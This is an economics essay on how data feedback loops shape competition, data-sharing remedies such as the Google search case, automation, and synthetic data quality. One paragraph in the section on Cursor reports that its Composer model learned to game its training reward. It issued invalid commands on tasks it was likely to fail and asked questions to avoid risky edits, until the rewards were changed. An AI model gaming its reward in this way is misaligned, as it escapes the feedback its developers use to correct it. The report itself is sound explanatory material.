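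Hagiu and Wright find that across-user learning is generally more profitable for the leader than within-user learning. Suppose learning can add at most £4 to a product's value. An incumbent has reached that limit, and an entrant has the same basic product and learning curve but no data. With across-user learning, each customer is too small to affect the entrant's progress and sees only a product that is £4 worse, so the incumbent can charge £4 above cost for ever. With within-user learning, a customer who switches gets all the benefit of training the new product, which will eventually be as good as the old one, so the incumbent can charge only about 90p above cost.

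The same condition determines which firm wins in both cases. Profits differ only if customers look several years ahead. If households think only about this year's comfort, a thermostat maker can charge the full £4 as well.

### When customers need to agree

With only one kind of learning, customers in the baseline model have no reason to care what other customers will choose next. They do have a reason when a product learns both from all its users and from each user individually. For example, two new search engines might both be free. After the first period, an engine that everyone uses is worth £3 more per period because it learns from all its users, and £2 more to anyone who has used it before. If people expect everyone else to choose this incumbent, someone who tries the entrant for one period and then returns loses £2 from personal learning in the next period, worth £1.80 today. Someone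 who stays with the entrant gives up even more, because the incumbent learns from everyone else.

The entrant can therefore be sure of winning only if its basic product is at least £1.80 better per period. If it is £1 better, customers would all gain by moving together, but none wants to move alone. This *coordination problem* makes the outcome inefficient whenever customers expect each other to choose the worse product. The problem disappears if either kind of learning is missing. Hagiu and Wright conclude that Google probably benefits from real network effects in search, even though users can switch to Bing freely.

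If a product improves while customers are using it, or if they buy a device once and keep it for years, they also need to guess what other customers will do. When a product improves during use and customers expect others to choose the incumbent, they judge the entrant as if it were one period of learning behind. This matters most when the entrant still has a lot of room to improve. But Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning*, a policy article, that network effects based on data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in.

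### A market that tips

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a more worrying conclusion with a different model. Their firms offer a free service and earn the same advertising revenue from each user. They take turns to improve their quality, and an improvement of size *x* costs

$$\frac{\gamma x^2}{2} + \alpha x(1-D)$$

*D* is the firm's market share in the previous period, *γ* measures how hard it is to innovate, and *α* measures how much data helps. More users give a firm more data, which makes further improvements cheaper. The data-related part of the cost is four times as high for a firm with 20% of users as for a firm with 80%.

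Suppose *γ* is 1, *α* is 0.5, and each firm considers only the current period. The larger firm has 60% of users and moves first. It improves its service by 0.3, which raises its share to 75%. The smaller firm responds with an improvement of only 0.125, because it now has less data, and the larger firm's share falls to 69%. Over the next three turns, that share goes to 86%, 82%, and 100%. The smaller firm then stops improving, because even a slight improvement would cost as much as it earned. The larger firm has no reason to improve further either.

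Prüfer and Schottmüller call this *market tipping*. They prove that it happens from almost any starting difference in quality if competition lasts long enough. The dominant firm then stays dominant, and neither firm has much incentive to innovate. They also argue that dominance can spread to connected markets, where data from one service helps improve another. For instance, a search engine's data on what people look for could help it sell travel services.

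How long the market takes to tip depends on *α*. Their proof puts an upper limit on the range of starting differences from which both firms can keep some customers. With the numbers above, that limit shrinks by 20% every two periods, but with *α* at 0.01 it shrinks by only 0.5%. So if data makes improvements only slightly cheaper, the proof allows competition to last hundreds of periods.

### Why the models disagree

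Economists had long studied similar competition between firms that learn from production experience rather than data. In 1994, Cabral and Riordan modelled two firms that set prices while their unit costs fall with past output. The leader's lower costs help it win more sales and extend its lead, until its costs reach a minimum. Some buyers strongly prefer the follower's product, so the follower always makes some sales and eventually reaches the minimum too. The two firms then share the market equally.

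| | Cabral and Riordan | Hagiu and Wright (baseline) | Prüfer and Schottmüller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms choose | prices | prices | improvements in quality |
| Learning | lowers production costs to a minimum | raises the product's value | makes improvements cheaper |
| Follower's sales | always some | none | can fall to zero |
| Long run | equal shares | the more valuable firm serves everyone | one firm dominates and innovation slows |

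Two assumptions explain most of the disagreement. The first is whether learning eventually stops improving the product. Prüfer and Schottmüller set no limit on quality, so the leader keeps the advantage of cheaper improvements however good its product becomes. They acknowledge that with a limit the follower could catch up, as in Cabral and Riordan's model, if it kept some customers.

The other assumption is about prices. Hagiu and Wright also predict a single winner, and their efficiency result holds even if learning never stops, because a promising entrant can win customers by charging low prices. Firms in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model cannot do this, so a temporary lead can result in permanent dominance. Improvements in Hagiu and Wright's model also arrive automatically with each period of sales, so a dominant firm can't neglect innovation.

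The models also make opposite assumptions about how long data stays useful. Firms in Hagiu and Wright's model never lose what they have learned, while firms in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model use only the previous period's data. The useful life of real data falls somewhere between these extremes.

The price assumption also affects whether firms benefit from having more to learn. Cabral and Riordan found that two identical firms would earn more with nothing left to learn, because they pass their future gains on to customers through low prices. Hagiu and Wright found that a winning firm with the better basic product earns more when there is more to learn, if both firms start at the same point on the same learning curve. This firm also discounts its prices, but learning widens its eventual lead enough to more than make up for the discounts.

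### When rivals pool their data

If exclusive data protects a leading firm, sharing that data should help its rivals. Tong and Manea (2026) ask when firms would share willingly in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*. Their model has two identical firms and two periods. Each firm buys machines, such as warehouse robots, and the data they generate makes all of that firm's machines more productive in the second period. If the firms pool their data, each learns from both fleets.

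Suppose two firms each have 100 robots. A robot trained on its own firm's data does 15 jobs an hour, and one trained on data from all 200 robots does 19. If the price of a job is fixed, both firms earn more from the same robots by pooling their data, so pooling raises welfare.

The firms still buy too few robots in the first period. Suppose the firms pool their data, and each extra robot bought in the first period raises every robot's output in the second period by 0.035 jobs an hour. The extra robot then adds 22.5 jobs an hour for its owner: 19 from its own work and 3.5 from improving the owner's other robots. It also adds 3.5 jobs an hour for the rival, but the owner ignores this gain when deciding how many robots to buy. A subsidy for early purchases could correct the shortfall.

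Pooling may lead firms to buy more or fewer robots early on than they would with separate data, depending on whether learning is still steep at the pooled level. Suppose that, with separate data, an extra robot raises the output of each of its owner's robots by 0.045 jobs, so it is worth 15 + 4.5 = 19.5 jobs to its owner. Pooling raises this to 22.5, and firms buy more. But if learning levels off soon after 100 robots, a robot trained on pooled data might do only 16 jobs an hour, and an extra robot's data might add just 0.002 jobs to the output of each of its owner's robots. The extra robot would then be worth 16.2 jobs, and firms would buy fewer, relying on data they already have. At a fixed price, pooling raises welfare even in this case. These figures leave out the robots that firms add in the second period.

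Competition for the same customers can make pooling data unprofitable. Suppose the price of a job is £100 minus £1 for every thousand jobs the firms sell in total, and pooling raises output by 20%. If the firms sell 40,000 jobs before pooling, sales rise to 48,000, the price falls from £60 to £52, and their combined revenue grows from £2.4 million to £2.5 million. If they already sell 60,000, the price falls from £40 to £28 and their revenue shrinks from £2.4 million to £2 million. If their fleets are fixed in size, the firms share data willingly only when doing so raises their combined revenue. This happens when demand is elastic, meaning that sales rise by a larger percentage than the price falls.

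When learning is steep, each firm has more to gain from pooled data, but its own data is also more useful to its rival. Adding competitors can make sharing more or less attractive, depending on the market. In Tong and Manea's simulations, the gain from pooling rose slightly with the number of firms where demand was elastic, shrank in a maturing market, and was negative throughout where extra output made the price collapse.

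Tong and Manea infer that compulsory sharing is least likely to be beneficial for necessities, which people buy in similar amounts whatever the price. The firms' losses alone don't establish this. In the example with 60,000 jobs, the firms lose £384,000 in revenue, but customers gain £792,000 from cheaper and more plentiful jobs. A rule might be needed here because the firms refuse to share. The stronger argument against such a rule is that firms may buy fewer robots if they know they will have to share the data.

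### Compulsory sharing

Prüfer and Schottmüller favour compulsory sharing because it gives both firms the same costs of innovation. In the earlier example, if each firm could use data from all users, each would improve its service by 0.5 on its turn. The larger firm's share would alternate between 85% and 60% instead of reaching 100%, and it would innovate more than without sharing. Prüfer and Schottmüller find that the overall effect on welfare is ambiguous, but likely to be positive if data strongly affects costs.

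Hagiu and Wright raise a different problem, which is that an entrant competes less hard for customers if it expects to receive the incumbent's data anyway. Suppose data can add at most £4 to the value of each firm's product. The incumbent has reached that limit, while the entrant has no data but a basic product worth £2 more. Without a sharing rule, the entrant wins immediately by charging £2 below cost. If the incumbent must hand over its data at the end of the first period, the entrant doesn't need low prices to attract customers and learn from them, so it charges its full cost and waits. The incumbent can then keep its customers for that period while charging £2 above cost, which leaves each of them £2 worse off than without the rule. From then on, the entrant wins with a fully trained product, but customers get the same value for money as they would have without the rule.

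The rule still creates value because nobody has to use an untrained product, and the two firms together gain about £9 per customer. But if the basic products are equally good, customers benefit too, because the entrant would not have offered discounts without the rule, and once it has the data, competition saves each customer £4 a period. With these numbers, the rule helps customers if the entrant's basic product is less than about 87p better, and hurts them if the advantage is between 87p and £4. Sharing is therefore best for customers when the firm that receives the data is too far behind to compete without it. The published version of the paper, *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), extends the policy analysis to user privacy and "killer data acquisitions".

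### The Google search case

The American case against Google has put compulsory data sharing into practice. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. Google paid companies such as Apple to make it their default search engine, and the court found that these contracts kept searches away from rivals and denied them the scale they needed to compete. The court did not object to learning from users as such.

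The court entered its final judgment on 5 December 2025, according to a brief by Public Knowledge (2026), an advocacy group that supports the remedies. Google has to share search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results to show, which is called *syndication*. PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies* reports that the judgment runs for six years and that most of it takes effect 180 days after entry.

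Google appealed on 16 January 2026 and asked the court to pause the data sharing, as Berg (2026) reported in *Google Appeals DOJ Search Win, Seeks Data-Sharing Stay*. In July the government defended the ruling and asked the appeals court to make the trial judge consider harsher remedies, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026). Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly finding and argues that competition on the merits never breaks antitrust law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

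The government filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on 21 October, when the appeals court had not yet scheduled oral argument. Both sides have asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google objects that the government's proposed measures for carrying out the judgment go beyond what the trial court ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

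Hagiu and Wright's objection to data sharing that firms expect seems weaker in search than in their example. Search engines charge users nothing, so rivals have no ordinary price discounts to withdraw, although they could spend less on improving their results or on default placement. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model fits a free service better, but it predicts fast tipping only if data makes a large difference. The measurements from Bing suggest that Google's data would improve Bing's results slightly and lead few users to switch. Compulsory sharing may therefore do less to restore competition than the court's reasoning about scale implies, though a search engine smaller than Bing could gain more.

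The European Union has also ordered Google, under rules from July 2026, to share anonymised search data with eligible rival engines and with AI chatbots that search the web, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*. In September Google challenged the order and asked an EU court to suspend it, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's complaint that it would have to share people's private search history "without sufficient anonymization".

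Google has an obvious interest in this argument, but the problem is real. Rivals most need data on rare search phrases, since Cliqz fell behind Google mainly on those. Rare phrases are also the most likely to reveal who typed them, so removing them protects users but makes the shared data much less useful.

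## Data that trains machines to do the work

In the loops described so far, data helps a firm make better decisions or products, but people still do the work. Records of that work can also train a program to do it. The program's output becomes a new record, which can train the next version.

### Learning from accepted and rejected code

Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, has described such a loop. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Cursor uses the accepted and rejected suggestions to train the model. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, published by Cursor in September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

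The method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions, gets a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those that earned more. In a simplified version of Cursor's scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

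so the model does best if it stays silent whenever the chance of acceptance is below 25%.

The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the same number of requests led to only about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79, which is an improvement because they see 21 fewer bad ones. The post doesn't report whether people used the editor more as a result. Fewer suggestions also mean about a fifth fewer accept-or-reject decisions to train on, which slightly weakens the loop.

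Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle in which the company collects users' reactions, retrains the model and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a test comparing versions on real users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post also mentions that use had grown 10- to 100-fold, but it doesn't attribute this growth to the retraining, and gains of 2–3% could hardly explain it.

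More feedback can also teach a model the wrong behavior. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by issuing one on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point, it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Collecting more data under the old rules would have reinforced both behaviors, so Cursor changed the rewards.

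Other companies report similar gains in less detail. GitHub says that training its coding assistant, Copilot, on data from Microsoft employees raised acceptance rates for its suggestions, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. Since April 2026, GitHub has also trained on data from individual users who don't opt out.

*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani et al., 2026) describes a program that drafts tax returns for accountants at the firm Crete. According to *Vertical AI Agents with Codex CLI* (2026), the accountants' corrections became tests, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex rewrote the software around the language model to pass them. The improvement did not come from a new model. The article reports that accuracy rose from 25% to 97% in six weeks, but the two figures seem to measure different things, so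 the size of the gain is unclear.

All of this evidence comes from companies describing their own products. It supports the claim that records improve a product, but not that a better product gets used more.

### An economy made of tasks

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model what happens if this kind of loop runs through a whole economy. Their examples are self-driving cars, which collect data on every trip, and attempts to record office workers at their computers. For work that AI can't yet do, companies hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce training examples. Farboodi, Koh and Xia expect this to be temporary and think ordinary production will later supply the data.

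In the model, firms combine many tasks into one final good. Workers are equally productive at every task. Capital, which here means computers and robots that run AI, has a different productivity in each task:

$$f_i D_i^\eta$$

*D<sub>i</sub>* is the data about task *i*, and *f<sub>i</sub>* measures how easily machines learn the task. The exponent *η*, between 0 and 1, is the elasticity of machine productivity with respect to data. If *η* is 0.2, doubling the data makes machines 15% more productive. Each unit of a task done by a person or a machine adds one unit of data about that task, and the data never goes out of date. Total labour and capital are fixed at first.

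Firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Suppose a worker earns £20 an hour and handles ten insurance claims in that time, so each claim costs £2. A machine that rents for £10 an hour and handles four claims costs £2.50 per claim, so the worker keeps the task. But each claim the worker handles adds to the data that trains the machine, so labour, in the paper's words, "trains its own replacement". Once the machine can handle six claims an hour, each costs £1.67 and the firm automates the task.

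But if machines become very productive at other tasks, firms compete for them, and the rent may rise too, to £15. Handling a claim by machine then costs £2.50 again, so the worker is still cheaper. Whether people keep any tasks in the long run depends on how fast the rent rises compared with the machines' productivity at the tasks people still do.

### Full or partial automation

The answer depends on how easily firms can replace one task with another, which is measured by the *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*. If one task's price halves relative to another's, firms use $2^\sigma$ times as much of it relative to the other. When *σ* is low, firms need the tasks in nearly fixed proportions, such as building a car's engine and fitting its brakes.

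Farboodi and her co-authors prove that the economy approaches full automation if

$$\sigma \le \frac{1}{\eta}$$

When *η* is 0.2, the threshold is 5. To see why, suppose machines learn two automated tasks equally easily, but there is 32 times as much data about the first. Since $32^{0.2}$ is 2, machines are twice as productive at the first task, so it costs half as much as the second.

If *σ* is 2, firms produce four times as much of the first task. New data then arrives in a ratio of 4 to 1, well below the existing 32 to 1, so the gap narrows. If *σ* is 6, they produce 64 times as much, and the gap widens. If *σ* is 5, new data arrives at 32 to 1 and the ratio stays the same. The gap widens only when substitution toward the first task is strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns to data.

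Below the threshold, no small group of tasks can absorb all the capital. Machines keep improving at the tasks people still do, and the rent doesn't rise fast enough to protect workers. Above it, capital concentrates in the tasks with the most data. Moving a machine to a data-poor task would mean giving up more valuable work elsewhere, so people keep some tasks permanently, and firms may even return some automated tasks to workers. This second result also requires that some tasks be sufficiently easier for machines to learn than others.

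Nobody has measured *η* for a whole economy. Farboodi and her co-authors base the equation on scaling laws and make what they admit is a substantial assumption, that productivity is the reciprocal of a program's error or a power of that reciprocal. If it is simply the reciprocal, the scaling-law exponents given earlier, 0.28 and 0.37, would put the threshold at about 3.6 or 2.7. Many tasks are poor substitutes for each other. For example, a hospital can't replace surgery with more diagnosis. In the model, this points towards full automation, but that conclusion depends on the assumed link between error and productivity.

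### Wages and the last tasks

If all tasks are alike and each worker produces one unit, total output is

$$Y = L + KD^\eta$$

where *L* is the number of workers, *K* the number of machines and *D* the data about each task. Take 100 workers, 100 machines and an *η* of 0.2.

| Data per task | Output per machine | Total output | Share of tasks done by people | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 50% | 1 |
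| 100,000 | 10 | 1,100 | 9% | 1 |
| 10 billion | 100 | 10,100 | 1% | 1 |

Output rises fiftyfold, but the wage stays the same. When tasks differ, wages rise at first and then level off. Cheaper machine-made tasks make the remaining human work more valuable, but displaced workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, and in the long run the two effects cancel out. The model has no unemployment, so it does not cover people who fail to find new work.

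Above the threshold, wages grow without limit, because people permanently keep some tasks while everything used alongside those tasks gets cheaper. In the long run, workers in this model gain less when their tasks are harder to replace, because firms need a lot of those tasks done, and doing them generates the data that eventually automates them.

Full automation can take a very long time. With fixed capital, people's share of tasks eventually falls in proportion to

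$$t^{-\eta/(1-\eta)}$$

where *t* is time. With *η* at 0.2 the exponent is −¼, so halving the share takes 16 times as long. If people did 10% of tasks after ten years, they would still do 5% after 160. With *η* at 0.5, the share would reach 5% after only 20 years.

Most of the transition can still be fast despite this slow ending. In one of the paper's simulations, automation moves quickly until machines do about 95% of tasks, and only then slows down. The slowdown would do little to help workers whose tasks are automated earlier.

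### Data that carries over

In the model so far, data about one task is useless for every other. In practice, a language model trained on emails may also get better at advertising copy, though probably not at mathematical proofs. Farboodi and her co-authors show that if such links connect every task to every other, directly or through a chain, the economy approaches full automation whatever the values of *σ* and *η*. Tasks with little data of their own can then use data from other tasks, which stops the gap in machine productivity from widening for ever.

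These links can also delay automation. Suppose software tasks share a lot of data with each other but little with nursing. As machines improve at software, using one for nursing means giving up more software. If *σ* is 2, doubling machines' productivity at software raises by 41% the productivity they need at nursing before firms use them for it. If *σ* is below 1, improvement at software lowers that threshold instead, because firms then need more nursing to go with the extra software.

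The model assumes that every producer can use everyone's data for free. Two firms might agree to pool their robots' data, but Cursor owns its records of which suggestions programmers accept. If rivals have to collect the same data separately, automation should be slower than in the model, and some of the gains would go to whichever firm has the most users.

Free sharing also means nobody is paid for producing useful data, so the market generally produces the wrong mix. When *σ* is below the threshold, a planner would at first put more capital into data-poor tasks than firms do, accepting lower output now to remove bottlenecks sooner.

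### Why growth explodes

With a fixed number of machines, growth slows as returns to data diminish. This no longer holds once the economy can invest part of its output in new machines.

When machines do almost all the work, output is close to $KD^\eta$. Data is the sum of all past output. If the economy invests a share *s* of output, and output grows so fast that wear and tear hardly matters, capital approaches *s* times the stock of data. Replacing *K* with *sD* gives

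$$D' \approx sD^{1+\eta}$$

This is the growth equation from earlier with an exponent above 1, so output reaches infinity in finite time, however small *η* is. Farboodi and her co-authors prove this when households choose how much to save, tasks are identical and no data is shared.

One premise is that doubling the machines doubles output once labour no longer matters. Capital then contributes 1 to the sum of elasticities, and any gain from data pushes the total above 1. If scarce land or energy reduced capital's contribution to 0.7, and data's contribution *η* were 0.2, the total would be 0.9 and growth would slow. Solow's objection to models with exactly constant returns to capital applies here too.

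The paper also assumes that data can raise machine productivity without limit, leaving out the floor on error that scaling laws include. If productivity had a ceiling, investment could still produce steady exponential growth, but not explosive growth. Farboodi and her co-authors reply that automation depends on the cost of using machines, which would also fall as capital accumulates. That is a good argument for full automation, but it doesn't show that growth would still be explosive.

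### Does training data last?

The paper also relies on data keeping its value. Each task stays the same, so a machine that has learned it can always do it. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's earlier model, data loses value because the best way to produce keeps changing.

Cursor's experience partly supports this. The training method for Tab needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to collect new ones after every update, which takes one and a half to two hours. The data therefore goes out of date within hours, but the next version retains what the model learned from it.

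Tax advice is a harder case for the premise. If a government changes the tax relief on pension contributions, a program trained on old returns can still read a payslip and add up the figures, but its pension advice may be wrong. The premise still holds if advice under the new rules counts as a new task, an extension that Farboodi and her co-authors sketch. In it, people do new tasks first because machines have no data about them, and their work produces the data that later lets machines take over.

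How much work people keep depends on how fast the rules change and how much old data still helps. If 10% of an adviser's work is new each year and a machine needs two years of records to learn it, people do about 20% of the work at any time. If the machine can learn a new rule within a month, perhaps by reading the law, people do less than 1% of it. The tax program at Crete suggests that such fast learning is sometimes possible, since its developers could correct errors without retraining the language model.

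Growth can still explode when data goes out of date, but an economy that starts small may never reach that point. Suppose people alone produce 1 unit of output a year, the economy invests 20% of output, 10% of capital wears out each year, and each machine produces $0.1D^{0.2}$ units a year, where $D$ is the stock of data. If data lasts forever, growth eventually explodes. If 20% of the data goes out of date each year, an economy that starts with little capital and data settles at an output of 1.42 units a year. Growth would still explode in an economy that started several hundred times larger, because new data would grow faster than the losses.

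### Machines that learn from machines

Farboodi and her co-authors treat a unit of output as the same amount of data, whoever produced it. Cai (2026) argues in *Generative AI and Data Quality* that AI output is much less useful than human work for training later AI, so the data feedback loop can weaken itself.

As in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, each producer in this model tries to hit a moving target. The producer either does the work or pays for AI to do it. People rely on their own observations, while AI uses all past records plus a little new information of its own. Everyone's choices then enter the records that the next AI learns from.

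Suppose a dispatcher at the delivery company notices a new building site and sends an extra van, which adds new information to the log. An AI planner that sets the number of vans almost entirely from old logs may be more accurate on most days, but its choices mostly repeat what is already in them. This can happen even if the AI's own new information is as good as the dispatcher's, because the AI gives it less weight.

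If *a* is the precision of the AI's new information and *h* the precision of what it knows from past records, the weight on the new information is

$$\frac{a}{a+h}$$

and the value of the resulting record depends on the square of that weight. Cai sets *a* at 8, compared with 100 for a person, which leads to the paper's headline figure that AI's new information has 8% of the quality of people's. The records themselves are worth far less. When people do all the work, *h* is about 94, so the AI's weight is 0.08, while a person's is 1 in this calibration. Squaring the weights makes an AI record worth about 0.6% of a human one.

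Cai then simulates a single large fall in the price of AI. Almost every producer switches to AI, and human work nearly disappears. Few useful new records then arrive, and the old ones lose value as the target moves. By the model's equation, *h* falls from about 94 to between 54 and 58. The AI becomes less accurate, and some producers go back to human labour. AI's share of production settles at about 75% in the detailed results, or 70% according to the introduction, which leaves people with 25% to 30% of the work.

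Cai's policy analysis treats one period of the model as about ten years, so that recovery could take a decade or more and would be little help to most of the people who lost their jobs. Its size also depends on how much labour costs vary between producers. Cai takes that number from the model of uncertainty traps, where it described the cost of investing. The simulation holds the price of AI constant after the first fall. If AI kept getting cheaper, fewer producers would return to human labour. Letting producers mix human and AI work reduces the loss of data quality but doesn't remove it.

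Producers ignore the harm that their use of AI does to everyone's future data, so Cai favours a tax on AI when its sellers compete. A single far-sighted seller would restrict sales too much even without a tax, partly to protect its future data, so the best policy would be a subsidy that starts at about 11% of the price and falls to about 3%.

The loop strengthens itself if AI produces better data than people do. Cai's example is the program AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. If AI information is 100 times as precise as human information, a 5% cut in the price of AI moves the simulated economy from no AI to complete automation.

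### How bad is synthetic data?

The figure of 8% comes from experiments with *synthetic data*, which is data generated by an AI system. Researchers train an image generator on real pictures, train a second one only on the first one's output, and so on. They then measure how far the images have drifted from real ones, using a score that rises as quality falls. The score rose by about 300% in an experiment by Bohacek and Farid, by over 400% in one by Alemohammad and colleagues, and by over 700% in one by Martínez and colleagues. Cai fits the model to the smallest rise, which is the choice most favorable to AI. The fit seems loose, however, because the score in the chart of the fitted model rises by at most 200%.

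These experiments are harsher than normal practice because each new model is trained on no real data. Developers can keep their old human data and add synthetic data to it, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), whom Cai cites, found that doing this instead of replacing the real data avoids the collapse. Language models trained repeatedly on their own output also deteriorate, losing rare words and ideas first. However, Cai's number comes from images and may not apply to other work.

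Some direct evidence supports the other half of the mechanism, that AI reduces the supply of human data. Cai cites a study by Rio-Chanona and colleagues in which weekly contributions to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 16% after the launch of ChatGPT. Some of those questions have presumably moved into private conversations with AI, where the company running the AI may be able to learn from them but its rivals can't.

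Programming also provides evidence against a general decline. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the model's improvement partly to generating more complex training environments, in which the model practises tasks. A developer can, for instance, delete a feature from a working program, ask the model to restore it, and run the program's existing tests on the result. Although the model wrote the code, the tests add information it didn't have. Cai accepts that newer models trained to reason step by step may produce more new information, and that concern about data quality may fade for the tasks they do.

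The contents of the records probably matter more than who did the work. In Cai's model, the records show the AI's choices but not how well they turned out. Cursor's records include the programmer's judgment of the AI's work, and a delivery log can show whether parcels on the AI's route arrived on time. The next model can learn something from such records even if a machine did all the work, so the decline should be worst where AI text and images spread online without anyone checking them. Tax advice falls in between, since an accountant may correct a draft within days, but the tax office can take years to challenge a return.
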